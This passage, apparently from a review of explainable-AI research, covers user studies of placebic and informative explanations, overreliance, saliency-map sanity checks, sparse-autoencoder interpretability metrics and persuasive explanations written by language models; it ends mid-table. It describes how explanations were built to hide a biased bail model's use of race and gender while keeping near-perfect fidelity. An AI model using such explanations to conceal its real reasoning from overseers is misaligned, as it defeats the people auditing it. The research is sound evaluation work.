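*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used this baseline in a larger experiment and also measured what people learned. The subject was Social Security, the American public pension, which most people can start drawing at any age from 62 to 70. Starting later means larger monthly payments for fewer years. Participants read descriptions of imaginary people, including their marital status, lifespan and basic benefit, and tried to choose the starting ages that would bring in the most money overall. The correct answers came from an online calculator.

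The 189 participants worked through 10 practice scenarios, then took a test with 10 more that paid a bonus for accuracy. After each practice answer, everyone saw the best ages and their own errors. One group of 63 saw nothing else. A second group of 63 also read a placebic explanation, for example that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The third group read an informative one, for example that this person would live a long time and should file later to get larger monthly payments. Nobody received explanations during the test.

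| Group | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Informative | 2.95 | 2.52 |

The informative group made significantly smaller errors in the test than the placebic group (p = 0.0025). It also did better than the group with no explanation, but the difference was significant for bonuses (p = 0.04) and not for errors (p = 0.07). The two measures can give different results because the bonus for an answer fell by a quarter for each year of error, so all answers that were off by four years or more earned nothing, however large the error.

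Placebic explanations did not improve performance. Shymanski and colleagues report that the placebic group and the group with no explanation were statistically equivalent, meaning they could rule out a difference of more than half a year between the groups' average errors. That margin is wide for this experiment, because even the informative explanations reduced the average error by only 0.35 years compared with no explanation.

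Most of the informative group's lead had already appeared during practice. From practice to test, its average error fell by 0.43 years, compared with 0.36 for people with no explanation and 0.31 for the placebic group. The explanations could have helped during practice, since people read each one before starting the next scenario. But there was no test before practice, so the informative group may also have started slightly ahead by chance.

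### Equally satisfied, but with what?

After the test, participants rated their agreement with short statements on a seven-point scale. The researchers wrote the statements, which had a narrower focus than the eight-statement satisfaction scale. Satisfaction with the agent, the part of the program that gave the explanations, was statistically equivalent in the placebic and informative groups. The groups differed by 0.04 standard deviations, and the researchers could only just rule out a difference of half a point (p = 0.048). A developer who relied on this rating would have had no reason to prefer the informative explanations, even though they taught people more.

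Only one of the three statements behind this rating mentions explanations. The other two are about enjoying the agent and the collaboration with it, so a pleasant agent could score well on both regardless of its explanations. Participants also rated how much the explanations had helped them understand the scenarios. The informative group gave somewhat higher ratings on average, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09), and the researchers could not establish equivalence either. Participants may have noticed some of the difference in quality.

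Placebic explanations did not make people more satisfied with the practice section than no explanation did (p = 0.61). Shymanski and colleagues had expected them to, and suggest that other parts of the program were already satisfying enough. The popular reading of the copying-machine experiment, that any reason is better than none, therefore did not hold for satisfaction here or in an earlier experiment by the same team.

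In that experiment, Shymanski and colleagues taught two chess tactics to people recruited online. The placebic group was told that a move was the most advantageous, while the informative group was told, for example, that it attacked the king and a rook at once. The score for each puzzle depended on the number of moves and the time taken. In the test, the informative group averaged 0.129 and the placebic group 0.102, which correspond to finding the two correct moves in about 30 and 48 seconds. This difference was significant, but neither group differed significantly from people given no explanation, who averaged 0.110.

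The placebic group had done well in practice, when the agent was still recommending moves, but its score fell by 21% in the test. Satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly between any of the groups. Each group had only about 30 people, so this is weak evidence that they were equally satisfied. The researchers also discarded puzzle attempts that were unfinished, very slow or full of mistakes. This left 70 people in the test and may have removed those who had learned least.

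In the Social Security study, some measures of satisfaction were related to performance. People who felt that the practice section had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors. This correlation (−0.39) accounts for about 15% of the variation in error between people. Those who found the explanations helpful also tended to make smaller errors (−0.32), but satisfaction with the agent had almost no relationship with error (−0.07).

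Even that figure probably overstates what a survey could show before the test. Participants saw their errors and bonuses during the test and gave their ratings afterwards. Those who had just lost bonuses had good reason to say that the practice had not prepared them, so the ratings may reflect people's results more than any awareness of how much they had understood.

### Preferring one explanation and deciding better with another

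Shymanski's participants had to learn a subject and then work alone. Many users of AI instead see a recommendation for each decision and choose whether to accept it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, studied this situation with photographs of 24 plates of food. The question for each plate was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of its nutrients.

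One kind of explanation showed four photographs of plates that the AI classed as similar. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, so that people could apply what they knew about fatty foods, as if following a rule. Buçinca and colleagues simulated the AI and made it wrong on a quarter of the plates. In one case it mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, a mistake users could discover by comparing the photographs.

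A group of 183 people were told how much fat each plate contained and had to predict the AI's answer to a question about the fat. This tests simulatability, which researchers often measure because it takes fewer resources than studying real decisions. Another 102 people answered the question themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw recommendations alone and 18 had no help. Everyone who saw explanations saw both kinds, one in each half of the session.

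| | Similar plates | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Trust among people predicting the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust among people making decisions (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People making decisions trusted the AI more when it explained itself with ingredient lists, and 63% preferred that version. But they caught more of its mistakes when it showed photographs of similar plates. The question had only two possible answers, so anyone who decided wrongly when the AI was mistaken had agreed with it. This overreliance was 52% with the lists and 37% with the photographs. A developer who chose the explanation people trusted more would have ended up with more overreliance.

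The two kinds of explanation led to almost the same accuracy overall, because the AI was usually right:

similar plates: 0.75 × 78% + 0.25 × 63% = 74%

ingredient lists: 0.75 × 81% + 0.25 × 48% = 73%

If the AI had been wrong half the time and people had behaved the same way, the figures would have been about 71% and 65%. The choice of explanation matters most when the AI makes many mistakes or when a single mistake does serious harm.

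Explanations as a whole seemed to help. People were right 74% of the time with them, 68% with recommendations alone and 46% without any help. However, the AI was right 75% of the time, so people with explanations did no better on average than if they had accepted every recommendation. The gain from 68% to 74% is also less certain than the reported p-value of 0.02 implies, because it rests on only 19 people without explanations and the analysis treats each person's 24 answers as if they came from 24 different people. Still, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

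### Why the preferences reversed

The 183 people who predicted the AI's answers had the opposite preference. Most trusted the AI more when its explanations showed similar plates, and 62% said they would rather use that version to judge the fat in food. Their predictions were equally accurate with both kinds of explanation, at 64%, so the prediction test did not detect the difference in overreliance either.

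Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the reason is mental effort. People found the ingredient lists more demanding to study. Predicting an AI's answers requires studying its explanations, but someone making a decision can skip a demanding explanation and accept the recommendation. The lists may also have made the AI look more competent because they seemed to require more thought.

A small follow-up fits this account. Eleven people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which probably made them examine the explanations more closely. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, like the people who predicted the AI's answers. But these participants were mostly graduate students who came to a laboratory, so they also differed from the online participants in other ways.

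The result limits what researchers can conclude from simulatability. A prediction test can measure what people are able to learn about a model when they have to pay attention, but not whether they will use that knowledge when making a decision.

Examples are not always the better form of explanation. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a 2023 stock-trading study by Cau and colleagues with the opposite result. When the AI was confident but wrong, people relied on it more with example-based explanations than with explanations based on features or rules.

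The effect can differ between users of the same system. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of individual predictions reduced overreliance among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking, but increased it among people who do. An average across all users could hide both effects.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe that they understand how something works until they have to explain or use it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In 2021, Chromik and colleagues looked for it among users of explainable AI. According to Shymanski and colleagues' summary, people who saw explanations of individual outputs overestimated their understanding of the system, especially if they were not experts in the subject. They rated their understanding lower after taking a test of it.

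Explanations of individual outputs make it easy for users to overestimate how well they understand a model. For example, a clinician who has seen the intensive care system highlight heart rate for five patients may feel familiar with the system, but have no idea what it would predict if a patient's heart rate were normal and their blood pressure fell. The five explanations don't cover that case, and the clinician may not notice the gap until somebody asks.

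Developers can therefore expect higher ratings if they ask users about their understanding right after the users read the explanations than if they test them first, even when the explanations are the same. The lower ratings after a test are not always more accurate, because a hard test can discourage people who understood the system well. Researchers need to compare the ratings with the test scores to find out which are more accurate.

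This may have happened to the eight people who felt they understood the nutrition app after reading placebic explanations. Eiband and colleagues never tested their understanding, so the study gave them no reason to doubt it.

### Explanations that help and please people

Satisfaction and usefulness can also rise together. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) asked 213 people to adjust an imaginary egg-cooking machine with six settings, such as the egg's starting temperature and the altitude. A program recommended values that were close to correct but needed adjusting. Participants had five attempts at each egg. They cooked three eggs with only the recommendation, then three more with an explanation of which settings to change and roughly what range to try.

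The proportion of eggs cooked perfectly rose from 29% to 54%. On five-point scales, people's ratings of how well they understood the recommendations rose from 3.38 to 3.92, and of how well they understood the machine from 3.12 to 3.70. They also reported more trust and less mental effort. The explanation's format (a chart, a list of rules or a paragraph of text) made no detectable difference.

These explanations contained much of the answer. For an ostrich egg, one stated that the starting temperature should be between 32 and 34 degrees, and the correct value was 34. People unsurprisingly found such advice helpful and understandable. The study had no placebic group, so it can't show how much of the increase in trust came from the content. Everyone also cooked the eggs without explanations first. The researchers varied the eggs to prevent people from reusing earlier settings, but they may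 still have learned something from three extra rounds with the machine.

### What explanations add to a recommendation

*The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025), a meta-analysis of studies on classification tasks, found that people performed better with the support of explainable AI, but that the explanations were not the main reason. The AI's recommendations can improve decisions by themselves. In the food experiment, recommendations alone raised accuracy by 22 percentage points, and explanations added another 6.

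Haag also found that the type of explanation made little difference. However, the measured effect of explanations varied with a study's risk of bias, the risk that weaknesses in its design distorted the result. Developers should therefore be cautious about expecting the gain reported in any one experiment.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests that explanations often add little because they can improve a decision only if they help people use information they would otherwise miss. Someone who reads the review "Orlov's new film has superb acting" has already seen the word "superb", so highlighting it is unlikely to help them judge the review better.

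The paper applies this reasoning to two earlier experiments, one on detecting deceptive texts and one on judging whether texts are positive or negative. It estimates that full use of the information in the texts could have improved accuracy over the AI's prediction alone by roughly 10% in the first experiment and 15% in the second. But in the second, the explanations added almost no information about the right answer beyond what people already had. Their failure to help was therefore predictable, and users could not have done much better by reading them more carefully.

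Most experiments also give people little chance to learn from their mistakes. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, a 2025 re-analysis, covers 74 studies of people working with AI. Only 10 had conditions in which participants found out whether their decisions were right, and only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed over time. None compared people who received this feedback with otherwise similar people who did not.

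Feedback lets users discover which explanations tend to accompany wrong answers. Loan officers who find out months later which customers defaulted might learn to distrust a certain kind of explanation, while participants in a ten-minute experiment without feedback could not. Short experiments, which find a small average benefit from explanations, might therefore underestimate the benefit to experienced users. They might also overestimate it if people stop reading explanations once they are used to a system.

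### Useful explanations can still be unfaithful

None of the above experiments on placebic explanations, food or eggs measured faithfulness. Eiband's app and Buçinca's AI had no working model for an explanation to describe accurately. In both of Shymanski's experiments, the researchers wrote the explanations by hand. They intended the ones about Social Security to reflect the calculator accurately, but did not test this. Chakraborty and colleagues generated explanations from a working program, but measured only how people responded to them.

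*Explanations are a Means to an End* also measures information about the right answer in the two text experiments. An explanation could score well on this measure while misdescribing how the AI reached its prediction, as Jacovi and Goldberg's heat map of random words would.

Placebic explanations can also be faithful. The statement that filing at 70 would bring in the most money was true for the person in the example, but participants had already seen that 70 was the best age. Shymanski and colleagues treat false and misleading explanations as a separate category and leave them to future research. Their experiment therefore compares true statements that teach people something with true ones that don't.

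The informative explanations were also more about pensions than about the calculator. The calculator estimates how much money people would receive if they filed at different ages, whereas the explanation gives a general reason for people with long lives to wait. Suppose a fault made the calculator ignore lifespan and recommend 70 for everyone. For a person with a long life, the same explanation would still teach users something true about pensions, but it would misstate why the calculator recommended 70. Users could do well on such cases without anyone discovering the fault.

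## Convincing explanations that misrepresent the model

An explanation can match nearly all of a model's outputs, look right to people who know the subject, and still hide how the model works. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) deliberately built such explanations and tested them on law students.

### A biased model that law students trusted

The study was about bail. Soon after an arrest, American judges decide whether a defendant can go free until the trial. They are supposed to release only people they believe will not flee or commit another crime. Lakkaraju and Bastani had records of about 32,000 defendants, with 37 features each, including age, race, past arrests and whether the defendant paid rent.

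They first asked 47 law students which of these features a model should use and which it must not. All the students were somewhat familiar with bail decisions, and 16 said they knew the process in depth. Race and gender were the clear choices to forbid. The features students most wanted the model to use were whether the defendant had been in jail before and whether they had ever missed a court date.

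Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring both of the features that students most wanted. One of its rules classed African American men who did not pay rent as risky. The model was a short list of rules, so some of the students could read and judge it directly. The researchers also wrote three explanations, each a different list of rules that imitated the model.

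Forty-one of the students saw either the model or one of the explanations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Shown | Absent | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Shown | Shown | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second explanation | Absent | Absent | 97.3% | 70% |
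| Third explanation | Absent | Shown | 98.2% | 88% |

The third explanation left out race and gender, which the model used, and cited jail and missed court dates, which the model ignored. Fidelity barely reflected these errors, because the explanation and the model disagreed on only about 18 of every 1,000 defendants. The researchers had warned students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most of those who saw no mention of race or gender trusted the model anyway. Their written reasons confirmed that race and gender mattered most to them.

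Judging by the percentages, the groups seem to have had only about ten people each (9.1% is one person out of eleven). The gap between the students who saw race and gender and those who did not is still far too large to be chance, at roughly 2 out of 21 compared with 15 out of 19. But one or two people could account for the gap between 70% and 88%, so it is unclear whether adding the wanted features made the explanation more convincing than just removing the forbidden ones.

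The researchers also tailored the explanations to the preferences of the students who later judged them. A company that wanted to hide a biased model could do this too, by first surveying its customers or regulators. The study does not show how often ordinary explanation methods produce the same result by accident.

The six remaining students used an interactive tool that let them explore several explanations of the model and ask, for instance, how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. This is encouraging, but with six people the true rate of trust could be anything from almost zero to over 60%. The tool also helps only people who think to ask the right question.

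### How perfect fidelity can mislead

Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead. The problem with the bail explanations therefore need not lie in the 2% or 3% of cases where they did not match the model.

Suppose that each person has two features. People accept the use of the first, x₁, but forbid the use of the second, x₂. In the population, the two are always equal. The model uses only the forbidden feature:

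model's output = 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

The explanation uses only the permitted one:

explanation's output = 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

Since x₁ = x₂ for everybody, x₁ is at least zero exactly when x₂ is. The model and the explanation give the same output for every person, so fidelity is 100%. But the explanation names a feature the model never uses and omits the only one it does use.

| | x₁ (permitted) | x₂ (forbidden) | Model | Explanation |
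|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real person | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Real person | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Invented person | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 1 |

The difference appears only with the invented person, because the two features never differ in real cases. Researchers normally measure fidelity on real cases, so they would miss the problem unless they changed one feature, left the other alone and ran the model again.

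Confusing two features matters even when they are equal for everyone in the current population. A regulator who has to decide whether a lender used race needs to know which feature the model used, and an explanation that names the other feature will stop matching the model as soon as the population changes. Suppose that a town's northern district has only Black residents and its southern district only white ones. If a model refuses Black applicants, the rule "refuse applicants from the north" will match all its decisions. When the first white family moves north, the model will accept them, but the rule will predict a refusal.

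Features in real data are rarely identical, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved a result for features that only partly reveal each other. They call a model or an explanation acceptable if it uses the features people want and none that they forbid. Some acceptable explanation will then disagree with the original model in at most this share of cases:

a + 2r + e

Here a is how often the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model, and r is how often the closest acceptable model does. The last term, e, is the fidelity lost by explaining that acceptable model in acceptable terms. If a and r are 1% and e is 0.5%, there is an acceptable explanation with a fidelity of at least 96.5%. The proof counts r twice because it goes from the original model to the acceptable one and back, and each step can add r to the disagreement.

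The quantity r is the one to worry about because it is small whenever the other features predict the forbidden one. If postcode, income and housing together predict race well, removing race from an explanation reduces its fidelity only slightly.

### Belief bias

The law students trusted the explanations that fitted their idea of how a bail model should work. This resembles what psychologists call belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one believes its conclusion instead of by its logic. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) illustrates it with two valid arguments. The first is that cats are animals and animals can't fly, so cats can't fly. The second is the same but with birds in place of cats, and people are more likely to reject it.

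Time pressure strengthens the bias. This is a concern for research on explanations because many participants are crowdworkers who earn more per hour if they work quickly.

González and colleagues tested whether the bias could change which explanation method ranks best in a comparison. Participants read a passage and a question, then predicted which words a model would select as its answer. If the model is usually right, people can pass this kind of simulatability test just by answering the question themselves.

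The researchers therefore used two models. One answered about 75% of the questions correctly. They trained the other to find the last word of the question and pick the first place where it appears in the passage. Asked when a word was first recorded, it would answer "recorded". Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw the ten words that one of two methods scored as most important. The first method used plain gradients. The second, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

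| Predictions that matched the model's answer | No explanation | Gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| Last-word model | 16% | 69% | 58% |

Integrated gradients did best for the accurate model, the kind researchers usually test. For the last-word model, where people's own beliefs didn't help them, plain gradients did best, by 11 percentage points. A developer who tested only the accurate model would have chosen integrated gradients.

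People without explanations never worked out the last-word rule, even though they saw the model's answer after each question. They gave the correct answer to the question 48% of the time and the model's answer 16% of the time.

Even with the accurate model, people without explanations found the correct answer only 46% of the time, compared with 88% for those who saw highlights from integrated gradients. The highlights may have helped people find answers in the text, or the groups may have differed in how hard they tried. In either case, some of the improvement may have little to do with understanding the model.

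In a second experiment, participants saw two models' highlighted words side by side and chose the model they thought would perform better. When one model was accurate and the other followed the last-word rule, they chose correctly 89% of the time with gradients and 95% with integrated gradients, a difference that was not significant. The researchers then replaced the last-word model with a weaker but sensible one, which scored about 20 points lower than the accurate model on a standard measure. Participants still chose correctly 85% of the time with gradients, but only 52% with integrated gradients, barely better than chance.

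About half of the comments on integrated gradients in that comparison complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant. González and colleagues point out that these words may have been closer to the models' real reasoning. Their experiments show that the choice of model can reverse a ranking based on human evaluation. They did not measure faithfulness, so the experiments cannot show which method was more faithful.

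### Data scientists and heat maps

Convincing explanations can mislead even people with technical training. Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists using two popular explanation tools and surveyed 197. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

Researchers who design explanation methods can also be misled by how the results look. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested heat maps of photographs, which developers had often judged by eye. An edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using any model, produces strikingly similar pictures. A heat map that outlines the bird in a photograph can therefore look as though it shows what the model recognised even if it doesn't.

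In their first test, they replaced a trained network's weights, the numbers it had learned, with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back until none of the learned weights were left. A heat map that explains what the network learned should change greatly as the weights are replaced. In the second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network to memorise the wrong labels. Its heat maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

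Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values when calculating gradients, failed. Its heat maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. On images of handwritten digits, it still highlighted most of the digit when the network had been trained on random labels.

With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible in the heat map after the researchers had randomised several parts of the network, so a viewer would have noticed little change. But the method also marks whether each pixel counts for or against the output, and those signs changed almost immediately. The outline survives because the method multiplies the gradient by the image itself, so the product has the shape of the picture even if the gradient is meaningless.

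*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results of the randomisation tests depend on the task, which is a reason for caution about these failures. If a photograph contains only one object, a heat map has little else to highlight, whether or not the model has learned anything. The paper therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another the shape. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so this test gave no reason to prefer either method.

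Failing a randomisation test is therefore evidence against a method on that kind of task, but not necessarily on others. Passing is weaker evidence in the method's favour, because a heat map can change when the weights are randomised and still be wrong about both the original and the randomised network.

### The interpretability illusion

Other researchers try to explain the parts of a model instead of its outputs. They take a single neuron, a unit in the network that produces one number for each input, and collect the texts that produce the highest numbers. If the texts have something in common, researchers may conclude too quickly that the neuron detects it.

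*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examines neuron 221 in the final layer of the language model BERT. Among questions from the website Quora, the neuron responded most strongly to ones about the meaning of songs. The pattern was so clear that the neuron's purpose seemed obvious. But among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most strongly to ones that began with a date and described historical events. In novels, its top sentences included ones in which characters took a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat.

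Neuron 221 was not unusual. The researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the program had selected them.

| How the program selected the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Highest for a single neuron | 80% |
| Highest for a random combination of neurons | 82% |
| At random | 14% |

The middle row is the most troubling because these random combinations seemed as meaningful as real neurons, though nobody had any reason to think that the model used them. Across the four collections of text, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns for each neuron.

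Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT represents sentences. Each sentence is a point in a space with 768 dimensions, and similar sentences are close together. The sentences furthest out in any direction are therefore likely to resemble each other, even if the direction means nothing. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of the space, so each has a different group of similar sentences furthest out in a given direction. The researchers add that annotators sometimes make mistakes. But the patterns were real properties of the sentences, and the main error was assuming that they described the neuron.

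They recommend testing an interpretation on several collections of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) follows this advice by using a varied collection and checking that each neuron's top examples come from at least two parts of it. It also focuses on neurons that help predict one particular word, which are more likely to behave consistently. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest responses all come from one kind of text.

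### Automated explanations of untrained language models

Researchers now apply the same idea on a much larger scale. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a list of many thousands. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to a single concept, which individual neurons often don't.

There are too many features for people to inspect, so a language model writes the explanations. It reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and describes what they have in common. A judge, usually also a language model, then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature. If half of them do, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect description scores 1. Unlike a plausibility rating, this score depends on the feature's behaviour, so it seems to solve the problem of judging explanations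 by eye.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied a randomisation test to the method in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took language models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters and replaced the parameters with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on both the random and the original models, and had a language model explain 100 features from each autoencoder.

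The trained and random versions often had similar scores, and for the largest model their results overlapped. Scores were close to chance only in a control that replaced each word's numerical representation with new random noise every time the word appeared. The gap was wider for small models, which may be why Anthropic researchers found in 2023 that such scores distinguished a random one-layer model from a trained one.

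The explanations of the random models could still be accurate. Even a random network converts the same word into the same numbers each time, so a feature can respond consistently to "nature", and "activates on the word nature" would describe it accurately. Heap and colleagues found that features of random models tended to respond to one or a few words. In trained models, features became less tied to particular words in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract ideas. The score is no higher for an abstract feature than for a simple one. A high average score is therefore poor evidence that researchers have found something the model learned, though they often want to use it that way.

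### Replies and further tests

Some readers compared the result to a famous brain-scanning study that seemed to find activity in a dead salmon. Most participants in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, thought the comparison went too far. One argued that the scores were similar because single-word features are the easiest to describe and predict, and noted that all three random-model features in an appendix were single-word features. Another blamed the scoring and expected trained models' features to be much better. Participants also quoted Anthropic's 2023 work, in which researchers looked at a random model's features and could not make sense of those that went beyond single words.

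These replies are largely compatible with the conclusion of Heap and colleagues, who claim only that average scores can't establish that sparse autoencoders learn something from trained models, not that they learn nothing. The critics' best evidence comes from people who examined the features directly, which the automated scores were supposed to make unnecessary.

Karvonen and colleagues also compared trained and random models for *SAEBench* (2025), a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders. On a model with a billion parameters, the automated scores were only slightly higher for the trained version than for the random one. The trained version did much better on most tests that used known concepts, such as whether a feature could identify a person's profession from a biography. Tests like these can detect differences that the automated scores miss. But part of the advantage came from the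 language models, not the autoencoders. Classifiers that used the models' internal activity directly, without an autoencoder, were right 94% of the time for the trained model and 84% for the random one. These known-concept tests also cover only concepts that researchers have already labeled, a small fraction of what a language model represents.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the explanation tool, a sparse autoencoder, instead of the language model. An autoencoder assigns each feature a direction in the model's internal space. In one version, the directions started at random and could move only a limited distance during training. The features still scored 0.87 to 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder.

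This version was less random than it sounds, because the limit let each direction turn by up to about 37 degrees and the rest of the autoencoder could learn freely. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given concept, but turning it 37 degrees toward that concept raises their similarity from about 0 to 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. In a stricter version, which fixed at random what each feature responded to, only about 30% of features had an automated score above 0.7, so the score does detect a severe enough fault.

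Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features to check whether autoencoders found the right ones. In the more realistic of their two settings, four kinds of autoencoder all accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth found 43%. As with fidelity in the bail study, an autoencoder could reproduce the data well without finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the whole approach.

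Researchers can also check whether the same features reappear when they repeat the training. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. About 45% of the features reappeared in nearly every run and 8% in almost none. Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing the unstable ones, so the stable features seem to matter more to what the model does. The researchers also ran the test on a GPT-2 with random weights. Its features could also get high automated scores, but they did not reappear from run to run.

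A reproducibility check would have exposed the random model here, but it can't prove that an explanation is faithful, because a method with a consistent bias would make the same mistake in every run. Features that change between runs are not always meaningless. Gerasimov and colleagues found that different runs often divided the same region of the model's internal space in different ways.

The automated scores also depend on how researchers set up the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the text dataset, the choice of examples, the language model that wrote the explanations and the wording of those explanations. These choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the differences between autoencoders that the scores are meant to measure. A small lead for one autoencoder may therefore disappear when the comparison is repeated with a different setup.

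*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also warns that automated scores alone may not be enough, but researchers still use them as evidence. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for example, reports a score of 0.866 for a language model designed to be easy to interpret and 0.565 for a small conventional one. This gap is much larger than those between the autoencoders Korznikov and colleagues compared. The paper justifies the score partly by its close agreement with human judgements of neurons. This agreement offers limited reassurance because Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns in random combinations of neurons as often as in individual neurons.

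## Persuasive explanations written by language models

A language model can write a fluent explanation of almost any output, including an incorrect output or one from a different model. Most readers have only the text to judge by, so a well-written explanation can convince them whether or not it is accurate. Several experiments since 2023 have measured how such explanations affect what people understand, believe and decide.

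### Turning numbers into stories

In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 turn Shapley values into stories. The prompt gave GPT-4 the prediction, the features of the case and their Shapley values, and asked for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about why the model could have made that prediction. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) distinguishes narratives like these, which link the features to the decision through cause and effect, from descriptions, which only put the scores into words.

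In the study for *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI With Large Language Models*, 66 people without training in data science read stories about two cases each, and in 93.2% of cases they agreed that the story was a convincing interpretation of the prediction. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes this as people finding narratives more convincing than the original explanations, in 93% of cases for Shapley values and 90% for counterfactual explanations. But the participants answered yes or no about a story and never saw the Shapley values, so they could not compare the two. The abstract of the paper's 2025 journal version also gives a lower figure for counterfactual stories, just over 78%.

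Thirty-six data scientists saw the stories alongside the Shapley values and found the stories convincing in 77.8% of cases. Five objected that the stories made assumptions that might not be correct. The data scientists may have been harder to convince because of their training or because they could check the text against the numbers.

Another survey compared GPT-4's explanations with and without information about what had changed an image classifier's answer. In one example, the classifier had mistaken a lighthouse for a missile, and blurring a cloud in the picture changed its answer. When told about the cloud, GPT-4 suggested that the cloud looked like a missile's trail. Otherwise, it suggested that the lighthouse was shaped like a missile. For six such images, 82 people wrote their own explanation and compared it with GPT-4's. They rated GPT-4's at least as convincing as their own 75.4%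 of the time when it had been given this information, and 66.8% of the time when it had not. Most of the appeal therefore did not depend on the information.

Martens and colleagues also tested understanding by asking 68 people eight questions about credit decisions, four with a story and four with a chart of Shapley values.

| Task | Correct with a story | Correct with a chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
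| Predict the effect of changing two features | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Choose the statement that matches the story or chart | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Make the same credit decision as the model | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first two differences are statistically significant. The gain of 50 percentage points on the first task is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt told GPT-4 to end every story with a summary. The second task tests simulatability, so it is better evidence that people learned something about the model. However, each question was about a different loan applicant, which may explain some of the differences. The question in the last row has no correct answer. It measured agreement with the model, which the stories did not change.

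A story can also add errors. In Martens and colleagues' example, the story describes the applicant as living in their own house, but the data list the applicant as renting. Anyone with the data can catch that mistake, but assumptions are harder to check. Another story includes the assumption that a student's poor health could be affecting their ability to focus. A Shapley value can show that poor health lowered the predicted result, but not that it did so by affecting focus. *How good is my story?* (2024) therefore treats such assumptions separately from claims that researchers can compare with the Shapley values.

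### More reliance without more accuracy

Marusich and colleagues tested whether written explanations improve decisions. Their 320 participants read short descriptions of people from two public datasets and judged either whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o made a prediction in every case and was right about 67% to 69% of the time on students and 72% to 76% on incomes.

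For each of the two tasks, one group of 40 participants saw only the prediction. Three other groups of 40 also saw an explanation by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked to write neutrally for one group, somewhat persuasively for another and extremely persuasively for the third. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

The researchers registered three hypotheses before collecting the data.

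| Outcome | Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|---|
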